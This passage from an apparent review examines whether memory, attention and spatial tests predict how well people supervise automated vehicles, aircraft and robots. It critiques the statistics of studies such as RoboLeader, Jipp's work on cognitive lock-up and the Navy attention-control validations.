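A median split throws away information. It groups the person ranked 15th of 30 with the person ranked first rather than with the person ranked 16th, who may have scored one point less. With normally distributed scores, splitting one of the two variables at its median reduces a correlation by about a fifth, so a true correlation of .40 would look like .32. This loses about as much precision as dropping 11 of the 30 participants.

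Chance also partly determines which group a person is placed in. The attention questionnaire has good reliability, about .88, but if the 30 people filled in an equivalent questionnaire, about five of them would move to the other half.

Showing who benefits from automation is harder than showing who does well, because the researcher has to compare one group's gains with the other's. Suppose the gain from automation is half a standard deviation larger in one group. With 15 people in each group, this difference would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. The observed difference has to be at least three quarters of a standard deviation to be significant, so any significant result will exaggerate the true difference by half or more.

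Researchers can also wrongly conclude that only one group benefited if they test each group's gain separately instead of testing the difference between the gains. In an invented example, the high group improves by 10 points and the low group by 6, each with a standard error of 4.5. Only the gain of 10 is significant, but the difference between the gains is 4 points with a standard error of 6.4, so the groups may well have benefited equally.

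Four personal measures (the attention questionnaire, two spatial tests and gaming) and three outcomes (targets, awareness and workload) allow 12 tests of whether automation helps one group more than another. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 46%. The Spatial Orientation results, with p values of .030 and .028, are worth testing again, but employers shouldn't yet use them to assign people to different levels of automation.

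### Working memory in air-defence teams

McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, studied pairs of people defending an area in a simulation. Teammates communicated by chat, and an automated aid sent them advice in the same window. The researchers tested two levels of task load and three levels of aid reliability. The higher load reduced performance less when the aid was reliable.

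The researchers averaged the two teammates' scores on several tests of working memory. The average for spatial working memory, which is memory for positions, predicted team performance better than the other averages. This fits the RoboLeader results, since both tasks required people to keep track of where things were. Teams also did better when they exchanged more messages about enemy locations and more friendly remarks, but worse when they used more words overall.

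McKendrick and colleagues suggest using tests of spatial working memory to select operators and teams. For an employer who hires one person at a time, the prediction should be weaker than the team result implies. Suppose the team average correlates at .50 with team performance and the researchers paired people at random. One member's score would then correlate with team performance at only .50/√2, or about .35, because the other member's ability also affects the result. The average also can't distinguish two middling members from one excellent and one poor member. These pairs might perform quite differently if the stronger member can take over the difficult part, or if the weaker one holds up every decision.

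### What a model does with a new operator's score

*Statistical modelling of networked human-automation performance using working memory capacity* (Ahmed, de Visser and colleagues, 2014), a related study of networked drone supervision, found that working memory influenced how much task load and the quality of network messages affected performance. A single correlation can't describe this, because the relationship between working memory and performance then changes with the load. The researchers compared three kinds of statistical model for making predictions from working memory scores. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

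Linear regression puts the new operator's score into a fixed formula. Let W be working memory in standard deviations from the average, and let L be 0 for low load and 1 for high load:

predicted performance = 80 + 2W − 15L + 4WL

An operator one standard deviation above average (W = 1) should score 82 under low load and 71 under high load. An operator one standard deviation below average should score 78 and 59. The predicted gap between them is therefore 4 points under low load and 12 under high load. If individual scores typically differ from the prediction by 8 points, the 95% range for the first operator under high load is about 55 to 87, which includes the second operator's predicted score of 59.

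The formula also stays linear however far the conditions are from those in the experiment. If the load rose by six such steps instead of one, the formula would predict a score of −10 for the average operator. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recommend linear models for predictions close to the experimental conditions.

A Gaussian process has no fixed formula of this kind. It bases the prediction on people who have already done the task, and gives more weight to those whose scores and conditions are most like the new operator's. With only one previous operator, the calculation could look like this:

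predicted performance = average + 0.8 × exp(−d²/2) × (previous operator's performance − average)

d is the difference between the two operators' working memory scores, in standard deviations. The 0.8 allows for noise in the previous operator's result. If the average performance is 65 and the previous operator scored 75, the prediction is 73 for a new operator with the same working memory score and 66 for one whose working memory score differs by two standard deviations.

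The model also gives a margin of error for each prediction. If true performance varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the typical error is 6.7 points for the operator who resembles the previous one and 11.1 for the operator who doesn't. Ahmed and colleagues recommend this method for predictions beyond the experimental conditions. It doesn't supply knowledge about those new conditions, but the employer can see from the wider margin that this knowledge is missing.

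A Bayesian network stores the probability of each outcome under each combination of circumstances. Suppose that under high load 70% of people with high working memory perform well, compared with 40% of those with low working memory. For a new operator with a high test score, the network predicts a 70% chance of performing well under high load. It can also estimate working memory from performance. If half of all operators have high working memory and an untested operator performs well under high load, the probability that they have high working memory rises from 50% to 64%. A second good performance, if independent of the first, raises it to 75%. This is useful when an employer has work records for some people and test scores for others. However, dividing people into "high" and "low" loses information, just as a median split does.

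All three models depend on how strongly working memory is linked to performance. If the link is weak, a more complex model can describe the uncertainty better, but it can't make the test much more informative about the next applicant.

### Listening for call signs

A person who controls several aircraft may also have to follow the radio calls for all of them. Amaddio (2015), in *The Cognition of Multiaircraft Control (MAC)*, simulated this with 21 people, most of them graduate engineering students. In each eight-minute trial, they heard a radio call every five seconds and were responsible for either five or seven of 13 possible call signs. If a call was for one of their aircraft, they looked up a number on a grid and typed it in. Otherwise they typed zero. In half of the trials, some of the calls for other aircraft used call signs that the participants had been responsible for in the previous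 trial.

Average accuracy in handling calls ranged from 92% to 97%, and it was lowest with seven call signs when old ones were still in use. With five, people were more accurate when the old call signs were in use, probably because those trials always came second and people had practised by then. *The Cognition of Multi-Aircraft Control (MAC)* (Amaddio, Miller and colleagues, 2015), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that participants said they could comfortably monitor about six call signs on average, with answers ranging from three to eight.

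Operation Span, the working memory test with sums and words, did not predict accuracy (standardised coefficient .017). The only ability measure that did was the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school, with a coefficient of .25 (p = .035) after allowing for response time. People who said they were good at focusing their attention tended to be slightly less accurate (coefficient −.256, p = .078). None of the tests predicted how quickly people responded.

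Working memory may still matter for radio work. Almost everybody was at least 90% accurate, which left little variation for any test to predict. The call signs were also posted on the wall, and people who looked at the list more often were more accurate. People with higher Operation Span scores looked more often, too, so the list may have served them as a substitute for memory. On a real shift, looking away from a display to check a list might hurt an operator's performance.

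Amaddio points out that the sample was too small. A researcher needs 28 people to have a good chance of detecting a large correlation, 85 for a medium one and 783 for a small one, according to a standard guide. The thesis nevertheless reports a correlation of −.223 between self-rated focusing and accuracy as significant. That calculation appears to treat each person's four trials as coming from different people. With one score per person, a correlation would have to exceed .43 to be significant in a group of 21.

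The timing of the tests also weakens the case for using these measures in selection. Participants took Operation Span in the break between the second and third trials and rated their attention after the last one. Someone who had just struggled with the radio calls might rate their attention lower, although the results tended in the opposite direction. Only the GRE scores, which Amaddio took from student records, could have been available to an employer deciding whom to train.

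### Choosing routes and overriding the automation

Working memory capacity and numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, both predicted how accurately university students and military personnel chose routes for drones in a simulation. Participants earned points for finding targets and had to weigh each target's value against the chance of finding it. For example, a 30% chance of 100 points is worth more on average than a 60% chance of 40 points (30 points against 24). People chose better when icons showed the relevant information than when they had to read it from a table.

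This task tests how people decide where to send the drones, not whether they notice when one fails. But supervisors of several agents also have to choose which one to attend to, and Oberauer's definition implies that attention control doesn't include knowing which choice is right. A numeracy test might predict that part of the job better than an attention test. The GRE result and the strong results for number series in Burgoyne's study also suggest this, although all of these tasks used numbers in some form, and a job of watching video might not.

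Personality may affect whether people use the automation. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Matthews, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), 101 students supervised several drones while doing two surveillance tasks. Some participants had more demanding tasks than others, and some had a higher level of automation. People under high demand tended to rely on the automation less, even though it was quite reliable and the researchers had expected them to use it more to save effort. Those high in conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dutiful, were especially likely to override the automation under high demand. Distress and neuroticism, the tendency to feel worried or upset, were also associated with performance.

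This kind of conscientiousness isn't always an advantage, even though employers usually want conscientious people. Suppose the automation is right 85% of the time and an overloaded person is right 70% of the time. Someone who takes over every decision will do worse than someone who accepts all the automation's decisions, but someone who overrides only the decisions that look wrong could do better than either. The number of overrides doesn't show which strategy a person is using. Matthews and colleagues conclude that understanding overload requires knowing the operator's chosen strategy as well as how much attention they have available.

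### Predictions under different loads

Tests might predict performance better as the load increases, because easy work leaves few differences to predict. The results of Ahmed and colleagues suggest that load changes how working memory scores relate to performance. Most of the other studies provide little evidence on this. For example, spatial ability predicted how many targets people found in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the analysis combined missions with four and eight robots. Amaddio also combined the trials with five and seven call signs when relating test scores to accuracy. In the table, "rating" marks a questionnaire in which people described themselves.

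| Study and load | Measure | Predicted | Did not predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2010): 30 people, four or eight robots | Two spatial tests combined | Insurgents and bombs found | Awareness |
| | Attention control (rating) | Workload rating | Targets found, awareness |
| Chen and colleagues (2011): four robots, advice 60% or 90% reliable | Spatial ability | Targets found, route editing | |
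| | Attention control (rating) | Mainly gauges and communication | |
| Wright and colleagues: 30 people, three vehicles, three levels of automation | Spatial Orientation Test | Targets found and awareness, depending on the automation | |
| | Cube Comparison Test | | Targets found, awareness |
| | Action gaming (rating) | Awareness | |
| | Attention control (rating) | | Workload rating |
| McKendrick and colleagues: two-person teams, two levels of load | Team average of spatial working memory | Team performance | |
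| Ahmed and colleagues: several drones, varied load and message quality | Working memory | How much load and message quality affected performance | |
| Amaddio: 21 people, five or seven call signs | Quantitative GRE | Accuracy | Response time |
| | Operation Span | | Accuracy, response time |
| | Attention control (rating) | | Accuracy, response time |
| Route selection: students and military personnel | Working memory, numeracy | Accuracy of choices | |
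| Matthews and colleagues: 101 students, several drones, varied demand | Conscientiousness (rating) | Overriding the automation under high demand | |
| | Neuroticism (rating) | Performance | |

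## What the tests predict about noticing automation failures

Most of the studies of simulated vehicles scored how well people found targets, chose routes or completed a mission. A person can do well at all of these while the automation works and still not notice when it fails. Fewer researchers have tested whether scores on memory and attention tests predict who notices a failure and how quickly they respond.

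### When one failure follows another

People supervising several automated agents tend to respond late to a failure that occurs while they are still dealing with another, a delay that researchers call cognitive lock-up. The delay could matter a good deal because one failure often leads to others in quick succession, as Science Codex's *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* points out.

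*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (Jipp, 2016) tested whether ability affects this delay. In the experiment, 85 students monitored automated aircraft functions. A second failure sometimes followed the first. The students also took standardised tests of sustained attention and working memory, including how flexibly they could switch between mental tasks.

People reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first, as Jipp expected. Those with better working memory or better sustained attention reacted faster to both. She describes their advantage as small for the first failure and larger for later ones. This evidence is useful to employers because the study used performance tests, not questionnaires, to predict how people responded when the automation itself failed.

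High scorers' larger advantage on later failures may reflect general speed rather than resistance to lock-up. Suppose that low scorers take 20% longer to do anything. If high scorers take 5 seconds to react to the first failure and 10 to the second, low scorers will take 6 and 12. The gap doubles from one second to two, although low scorers are still 20% slower. Researchers can check for this by comparing ratios of response times instead of differences. The delay matters just as much to an employer under either explanation, but if general speed is the cause, a simple speed test might predict it just as well.

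With 85 people, estimates of the size of such effects are also imprecise. For example, an observed correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .09 to .48.

Response time also combines the delay in noticing a second failure with the delay in leaving the first one to deal with it. The 1972 crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 illustrates the difference. The crew were so occupied with a faulty landing gear indicator that they stopped monitoring their altitude. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, a review, suggests that the crash, though often cited as cognitive lock-up, may be a better example of distraction, because the crew failed to detect the more serious problem. A test of sustained attention might predict who will notice the second failure, and a test of mental flexibility might predict who will leave the first in time. Recording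 where people look would help to separate the two delays.

### When the automation gives wrong advice

Automation can also fail by recommending the wrong action, which the person then has to reject. *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), from Clemson University's CATLAB research group, compared correct and incorrect automation at various degrees of automation. A higher degree of automation helped people when the automation was correct and harmed their performance when it was incorrect. The harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also tended to trust the automation more.

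In a Clemson dissertation, *The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance*, Textor (2023) asked whether attention control explains such differences better than working memory does. The first of its two studies compared information automation, which gathers or organises information, with decision automation, which recommends a choice. People with better working memory made more accurate decisions with information automation, but working memory made no clear difference with decision automation. Textor's explanation is that decision automation, the higher level of automation, helped people with lower attention control more than it helped others.

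This explanation switches between working memory and attention control. This matters little if Engle is right that working memory tests predict performance mainly because they measure attention control, and Textor starts from that theory. Someone who doubts the theory can still conclude that decision automation narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers, but has less reason to be sure which ability separated them.

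Textor's second study tested how much adding attention control to working memory improved predictions of decision accuracy. The improvement was significant in most conditions, which directly supports adding an attention test when an employer already uses a working memory test.

This result is weaker evidence that attention control is the ability that matters. Even two tests of exactly the same ability would predict better together than one alone, because averaging them removes some of the noise. If both tests have a reliability of .70 and each correlates at .40 with accuracy, one test explains 16% of the variance and both together explain about 19%. To show that working memory is unnecessary, a researcher would also have to enter attention control first and find that working memory then added nothing, using tests of similar reliability.

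Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022) argue in their review, *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, that researchers should generally study attention control instead of memory-based abilities to explain performance outside the laboratory. Textor's result fits that argument, but Pak also supervised the dissertation. A replication by researchers who favour working memory would therefore be stronger evidence than another from the same group.

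Decision accuracy is also not the same as noticing failures. In this invented example, an aid recommends a choice to two people, one of whom scored higher on the tests:

| Correct decisions | Lower scorer | Higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 70% | 80% |
| When the aid is right | 95% | 97% |
| When the aid is wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Overall, if the aid is right 90% of the time | 88.5% | 93.3% |
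| Overall, if the aid is right 60% of the time | 69.0% | 82.2% |

With the more reliable aid, the two people are only five percentage points apart overall, half the gap without the aid. But the higher scorer is still twice as likely to make the right decision when the aid is wrong, so the test would be a good predictor of who catches failures. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy might miss this and conclude that good automation makes testing unnecessary. Trials where the aid is right and trials where it is wrong therefore need separate scores.

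### Who gains from more automation

Textor concluded that high-level automation helped people with low attention control more. This seems to contradict the RoboLeader convoy study, in which Wright and colleagues concluded that people who rated their attentional control highly gained more.

But that conclusion rested on self-ratings and weak evidence from pupil size. When Wright and colleagues instead divided people by their scores on a performance test, the Spatial Orientation Test, the low scorers gained more consistently from added automation. Textor found a similar pattern for a different ability, so the contradiction mostly disappears without the self-ratings.

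Reliability could still reverse the pattern in other studies. In the example above, the 90% reliable aid improves the lower scorer's decisions by 18.5 percentage points and the higher scorer's by 13.3. With the 60% reliable aid, the lower scorer does 1 percentage point worse than without it, while the higher scorer does 2 points better. CATLAB's finding that wrong advice did more harm to people with low working memory suggests that this could happen with real operators. An employer needs to know how often the automation is wrong before judging whether it will make up for weak attention control.

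Who benefits most from automation may also depend on the task. A decision aid supplies the answer, so a person who couldn't have worked it out alone has the most to gain. With RoboLeader, people still had to find the targets themselves, but it gave them time to do so by supplying routes and keeping the vehicles apart. People with good attention control might use that time better. Nobody has varied the task, the reliability and the type of attention measure in the same experiment, so this explanation is a guess.

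### Whether people know what they have missed

An operator who has lost track of an agent but believes they are up to date has no reason to go back and check it. *Individual differences in higher-level cognitive abilities do not predict overconfidence* (2019) examined who makes this mistake. In a challenging air traffic control simulation, the researchers compared how much participants thought they knew about the traffic with how much they actually knew.

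Neither working memory nor attentional control was significantly related to overconfidence, so an employer can't assume that an applicant with a high attention score will judge their own awareness well. People who described themselves as more impulsive tended to be more overconfident.

The null result is less conclusive than it sounds, because overconfidence is measured by comparing two scores. If researchers subtract one from the other, the difference can be less reliable than the scores themselves, as with the Stroop task. For example, if the two awareness scores vary equally, have an average reliability of .75 and correlate at .40, the reliability of the difference is only about .58. A true correlation of .30 between overconfidence and an attention test with a reliability of .85 would then appear as about .21, and a researcher would need about 175 people to have an 80% chance of detecting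 it.

People reported both their impulsivity and their awareness, so a general tendency to answer boldly or cautiously could account for some of the correlation between the two. Testing whether impulsive people also check the automation less often would help, because checking can be measured without relying on self-reports.

People were less overconfident in this simulation than in earlier, simpler laboratory tasks. The researchers suggest that frequent feedback may correct people's misconceptions about how well they are doing. If so, the design of the job could matter more than selection. People in an air traffic simulation soon see the consequences of a missed conflict, but someone supervising automation that rarely fails may go weeks without learning that they have missed anything.

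### Short tests for a long watch

Jipp's result for sustained attention suggests using a short vigilance test to predict performance on a long watch. Such a test resembles the job more closely than a Stroop test does. But if signals came as rarely as on Mackworth's clock, a 12-minute test would include only a handful, and the hit rate would be very noisy. A test designer can add signals or make them harder to see, though the test is then less like waiting for a rare failure.

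Gerald Matthews, Joel Warm, Tyler Shaw and Victor Finomore gave people a short set of demanding attention tasks before a longer vigilance task. They also asked about people's mood and used ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow in the brain. People who felt more engaged in the short tasks or had a stronger blood flow response tended to detect signals better in the longer task, although neither measure was a strong predictor.

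A measure of mood predicts best when it is taken just before the watch, because someone who is bored and tired during the short test will probably still be bored and tired half an hour later. This would help a shift manager decide who should take the next watch. It would be less useful to an employer who tests applicants in March for jobs that start in June, because the applicants' moods will have changed by then.

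### Ratings during the task

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) examines how well people's momentary states predict whether they will catch a failure. In the study, 204 students controlled a simulated sector of airspace. In each of three half-hour scenarios, ten pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The automation handled eight of these conflicts and missed two, which the students had to find and resolve.

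Half of the participants had automation that resolved conflicts itself by telling one aircraft to climb. The other half had a simpler aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the participant to decide whether the pair would conflict. People with the more advanced automation took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them.

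The simulation paused every three minutes, and people rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The automation failed about three minutes after some of these pauses. Griffiths and colleagues averaged each person's last two ratings before each failure and compared the result with that person's session average. They also compared each person's session average with everybody else's.

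The effects below combine both kinds of automation. The percentages are for someone who would otherwise have an 80% chance of catching a failure, assuming the published figures are odds ratios, as is usual for this type of analysis.

| When the rating is one point higher | than the person's own average | on average than other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 70% | no significant effect |
| Fatigue | 74% | 78% |
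| Trust | 84% | no significant effect |
| Engagement | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Momentary changes in workload, fatigue and trust helped predict whether a person would catch the next failure. People were less likely to catch it after their workload rose, but those whose average workload was higher than other people's were no less likely to catch failures. None of the four ratings predicted how fast people resolved the conflicts they caught.

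The table comes from eight statistical tests of accuracy, and Griffiths and colleagues ran another eight on response time. Sixteen independent tests would produce 0.8 significant results on average by chance, and the researchers found four. It is unlikely that all four are false, but one could be.

An earlier study by the same group gives a better reason for caution. It tested 102 students with the same advanced automation and found almost the opposite. People responded more slowly to failures when their trust had increased, especially if they already trusted the automation more than others did. People with low average fatigue responded faster as they became more tired, and workload made no difference. In the group with the same automation, the new study didn't reproduce the effects of trust or fatigue on response time, but it did find that workload affected accuracy. Griffiths and colleagues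 point out that the new participants reported more fatigue and workload, which might explain some of the differences. They call for further research, including with experts.

The analysis also doesn't account for which of the six failures a person was facing. If one of the harder conflicts came after a busy period, everybody would have reported a higher workload and then done worse. The amount of traffic would then have predicted performance too, and a computer can measure traffic without interrupting anybody. Asking people to rate their workload every three minutes may also have helped keep them alert, as a telephone call did for some of Mackworth's observers.

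### Trust and the complacency questionnaire

Some researchers have used attitude questionnaires to try to identify people who will check automation too little. The best known is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published in 1993. People rate how far they trust and rely on familiar automated devices, such as cash machines. The idea is that those with very positive attitudes will check automation less at work.

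Results on trust give limited support to this idea. CATLAB found more trust among people with lower working memory, whose performance also suffered most from wrong advice. An attitude questionnaire might therefore predict missed failures partly because it indirectly measures ability, which an ability test would measure better. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, people who trusted the automation more than others did were no worse at catching its failures, and people caught more failures when their own trust rose. The researchers suggest that trust may rise as people learn to predict what the automation will do, which also helps them know when to step in.

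People made these ratings about one particular system while using it. An attitude to cash machines is less closely related to the task, so it is unlikely to predict better. Trusting a system also isn't the same as being complacent, since someone who trusts a system that is right 99% of the time and checks it occasionally may be checking it as often as they should. Comparing how often a person checks a system with how often it fails would measure complacency more directly. Even that may not easily identify complacent individuals, because people in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues looked about equally often at displays that differed greatly in reliability.

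### What a stable score leaves out

Employers use attention tests to measure a fairly stable trait. But in the air traffic study, most of the variation in how people dealt with failures was within the same person, from one failure to the next. Griffiths and colleagues put this share at 63% for whether people caught a failure and 85% for how quickly they resolved it.

Differences between people account for only about 15% of the variance in response times. Even a perfect measure of a stable trait could therefore correlate with the response time to a single failure at no more than √.15, or about .39. Averaging six responses per person raises the limit to about .72. Real tests measure traits imperfectly, so their correlations will be lower than these limits.

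Only part of the remaining 85% comes from people's changing states, because some conflicts were harder to spot than others and some of the variation is chance. An employer could probably predict a much smaller share by asking people how they feel, since none of the ratings predicted response time in the combined analysis.

Suppose one operator's average response time is faster than another's by one standard deviation of the averages across people. If 15% of the variance in response times lies between people and the times are normally distributed, the faster operator will respond sooner to any one failure only about 62% of the time. Over a hundred failures each, that operator will almost certainly have the faster average. An employer with one operator and automation that fails twice a year may therefore never see the benefit of choosing well, while an employer with two hundred operators could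 see it within months, because there are many failures in total even if each person sees only a few.

People also adjust their attention to the occasion. Texas A&M Engineering's *Why focus changes when it matters most* (2026) describes research on professional baseball umpires and simulated driving. The researchers compared thousands of ball and strike calls with high-resolution tracking data to see which were right, and found that the umpires' attention varied with how important the moment felt to them. A selection test is important to somebody who wants the job, so they will probably concentrate as hard as they can for three minutes. The score measures what they are capable of, but two people with the same score may differ in how much of that capability they use on a quiet night when nothing seems to depend on it.

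To know whether an operator is fit to supervise automation on a particular shift, an employer would have to measure the operator's state at the time. Self-ratings may not work outside a laboratory, because operators who lose shifts by admitting to fatigue will soon stop admitting to it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest eye tracking and heart-rate variability as alternatives, but note doubts about how reliably physiological measures indicate a person's mental state.

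## Validating the tests on working operators and using them for selection

Validating a test means checking that its scores predict how well working operators do their job. Schrom, Sparks and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Attention Control Predicts Operational Errors in Expeditionary Robotics Warfare Operators*. They gave the three Squared tests of attention control to 65 U.S. Navy sailors, in six platoons, who operate underwater robots. The following week, instructors counted the platoons' mistakes during a five-day exercise. Sailors with higher attention scores had fewer errors in analysing the robots' data (r = −.34, 95% interval −.55 to −.09). Across the six platoon averages, the correlation was −.81 (−.98 to −.002).

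Most evidence about supervising robots comes from students in simulators, so results from working operators would be valuable. But the study had problems at several stages of the validation, and its evidence is much weaker than either correlation suggests.

### What the job requires and which errors count

A validation starts with a job analysis, which lists what people in the job do and which mistakes matter. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) selects trainees for DFS, the company that runs German air traffic control. Conzelmann, Heintz and Eißfeldt (2011) name job analysis as one of the four pillars of that selection. When DLR asked experienced pilots and controllers how their work would change, they said they expected monitoring and teamwork in highly automated workplaces to become a challenge (Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff, *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*).

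The U.S. Navy created the job of robotics warfare specialist only in 2024. In the exercise, each platoon set up a base and ran missions around the clock. The sailors planned each mission, sent out the vehicles, analysed the data the vehicles brought back and reported the results. They might make a planning error, such as setting a wrong waypoint, a vehicle error, such as launching late, or an analysis error, such as mislabelling an object on the seabed. Vehicle errors are the most similar to poor supervision of automated agents, while analysis errors are more like failing to check an agent's finished work properly.

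Researchers should choose the criterion before seeing the results. Schrom and colleagues set out to study mission errors in general, but their main finding concerns only analysis errors. In the table, a positive correlation means sailors or platoons with better attention scores made more errors.

| Type of error | Number in all six platoons | Correlation across sailors | Correlation across platoons |
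|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 11 | .19 | .39 |
| Planning | 10 | .24 | .47 |
| Analysis | 3 | −.34 | −.81 |
| All, including one safety error | 25 | .20 | .36 |

If the Navy had chosen total errors as the criterion, it would have had no reason to use the tests. Simon Squared, one of the tests, had a significant positive correlation with planning errors (r = .30, interval .05 to .52). Comparing three tests and their average with four error counts gives 16 correlations across sailors, so one could easily be significant by chance. Three were significant, but one was in the wrong direction, and the other two overlap because Simon Squared is part of the average.

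Schrom and colleagues suggest that high-scoring sailors may have happened to be in the platoons that made planning errors. That is plausible, but chance could equally have put low-scoring sailors in the platoons that made analysis errors.

### Testing before the results are known

The sailors took the tests in the week before the exercise, so performing badly in it could not have affected their scores. Ideally, the instructors who count errors would not see the scores, because they might watch low scorers more closely.

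The sailors took the tests in the platoon's boathouse, where there were some distractions. The researchers discarded 17 scores of zero or below because those sailors had probably misunderstood the task. Discarding them is reasonable in research, but an employer has to decide what to do about an applicant with such a score.

The sailors were also already in the job, with experience ranging from two weeks to ten years. Ideally, a researcher validating a hiring test would test applicants, hire some without looking at their scores, and wait to see how they do. Few employers will wait that long, so most validations use people who have already been hired or accepted for training.

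### Three errors and six platoons

A researcher needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, and 194 for a correlation of .20. The published statistics imply that 58 of the sailors had a usable attention score, only slightly fewer than the 66 needed to detect a correlation of .34. These required sample sizes are correct only if each person provides independent evidence.

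The researchers couldn't tell which sailor had made each error, so they counted it against everyone in the platoon who was awake at the time. If one sailor in a platoon of ten mislabels an object while all ten are awake, all ten get an error on their record. The correlation between attention scores and errors then depends partly on the scores of nine people who didn't make the mistake.

Researchers call such data nested because the individuals belong to groups whose members resemble one another. If 90% of the variance in analysis errors was between platoons, the 58 sailors would be equivalent, by a rough calculation, to about 25 independent people. The interval around −.34 would then run from about −.65 to .06. With only six platoons, even that interval is probably too narrow.

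The correlation of −.81 doesn't have this problem, because it treats each platoon as one case. But it rests on three errors in six platoons. If three platoons made one error each, they would be the three with the lowest attention scores by chance one time in 20. If a single platoon made all three errors, it would be the lowest-scoring one by chance one time in six. A correlation between group averages can also be much stronger than the correlation between individuals, so −.81 doesn't show how well the tests would pick out a good applicant.

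Schrom and colleagues also used mixed models, which allow each platoon its own average error rate. In these models, attention control had no significant effect on any type of error. For planning errors and total errors, the effect changed from positive to negative, which shows how much the simple correlations depended on differences between platoons. The models don't show that attention control is irrelevant, because when everyone awake shares every error, members of the same platoon differ mainly in when they slept, leaving little for an attention test to predict.

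The researchers planned to test another 30 to 35 sailors, or about three platoons. At half an analysis error per platoon, that would add one or two errors. It would help more to record who analysed each set of data and how many objects they labelled correctly. Each sailor would then have a score based on many decisions, and the researchers could compare sailors within the same platoon.

### What the tests add to existing ones

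Schrom and colleagues cite a study of 78 student naval flight officers who were training to be navigators (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025, *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*). Attention control explained 11.8% of the variance in the students' preflight training performance and 4.3% in their flight performance, beyond what the Navy's existing tests explained. The students took the antisaccade test and two longer attention tests instead of the Squared tests. In selective visual arrays, people remember the tilt of rectangles in one colour and ignore those in another. In the sustained attention to cue task, they watch a circle for up to 12 seconds and then identify a letter that appears in it for an eighth of a second.

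Adding the three attention tests to the existing battery in a regression raised the variance explained in preflight grades by 7.7 percentage points, not the published 11.8. The published figure seems to compare different groups of students. The existing battery alone explained 8.9% of the variance among 76 students, but 13.0% among the 52 who had also completed all the attention tests. For those 52, the battery and the attention tests together explained 20.7%. Subtracting 8.9 from 20.7 gives the published 11.8, while subtracting 13.0 gives 7.7. The paper's discussion gives a third figure, 10.4%.

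Much of the 7.7-point increase could be due to chance. In a group of 52, three useless tests would add about five points on average, because the regression fits chance patterns in the data. For flight performance, useless tests would add about six points, more than the 4.1 that the actual tests added. Neither increase was significant (p = .22 and about .59).

The results for the other trainees were mixed. Among 293 student pilots, none of the attention tests significantly predicted any training result; the strongest correlation was .13, between the antisaccade test and flight grades. Among 119 student air traffic controllers, selective visual arrays predicted who would fail academically (r = −.40). Adding the attention tests to the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers maths and verbal skills, significantly improved this prediction, but the number of trainees classified correctly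 rose only from 43 (76.8%) to 46 (82.1%) of the 56 in the analysis. In the full group, predicting that everyone would pass would have been right about 76% of the time.

These samples were too small to answer the question. The researchers calculated that with 78 people, they had only a 37% chance of detecting an addition of five percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting an addition of two points would require about 500 people.

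The evidence that attention control predicts performance independently of knowledge tests is stronger among people who hadn't already been selected. Mashburn, Burgoyne and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, attention, and psychomotor ability*, gave 474 civilians the Squared tests, a practice version of the AFQT and another knowledge test online. Attention control predicted performance on a simulated job with several tasks, and the knowledge tests didn't improve the prediction. In a second study of 321 people, the AFQT and processing speed did improve it. They also cite a study of financial workers in which attention tests predicted supervisors' ratings beyond what a knowledge test predicted. Supervisors' ratings are closer to real work than a laboratory game is, but they don't measure whether anyone caught a failure.

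### Correcting for people who never got in

A test looks worse than it is if the researcher has data only for people who passed it. The controllers in training had AFQT scores with a standard deviation of 11.6, compared with about 29.2 among young Americans generally. Nobody with a very low score was there to do badly. Researchers call this range restriction, and the standard correction is:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

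U is the standard deviation of test scores among everyone the employer could have chosen, divided by the standard deviation among those who got in. Here it is 29.2/11.6, or about 2.5. The correction raises the AFQT's correlation with passing the course without a setback from .26 to .56.

Correcting for range restriction can change which test looks better. Before the correction, the three attention tests explained 10.4% of the variance in how many parts of the course trainees had to repeat, and the AFQT explained 6.5%. After the correction, the attention tests explained 23% and the AFQT 31%. The Navy had chosen these trainees partly by their AFQT scores, so range restriction affected the AFQT most.

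The corrected correlation also depends on the comparison group, and few employers choose from the whole population. If the applicants' AFQT scores had a standard deviation of 15, the corrected correlation would be about .33. The formula also assumes that performance rises steadily with the score, with equal scatter, even at scores lower than those of anyone who took the course. It is safer to correct only to the range of actual applicants and to report the uncorrected figure as well.

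### Checking the prediction on new people

The last stage is to finalize the scoring rule and apply it to the next group. Two studies of naval flight students provide a partial check on the Squared tests. In *Evaluation of new measures of spatial ability and attention control*, 114 students took the tests before ground school. Flanker Squared predicted their grades and was the only new test that improved prediction beyond the Navy's battery. *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing* (Coyne, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) tested 307 students before flight training.

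| Correlation with | Ground school grades | First flights | Primary flight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop Squared | .22 | .00 | .19 |
| Flanker Squared | .29 | .20 | .25 |

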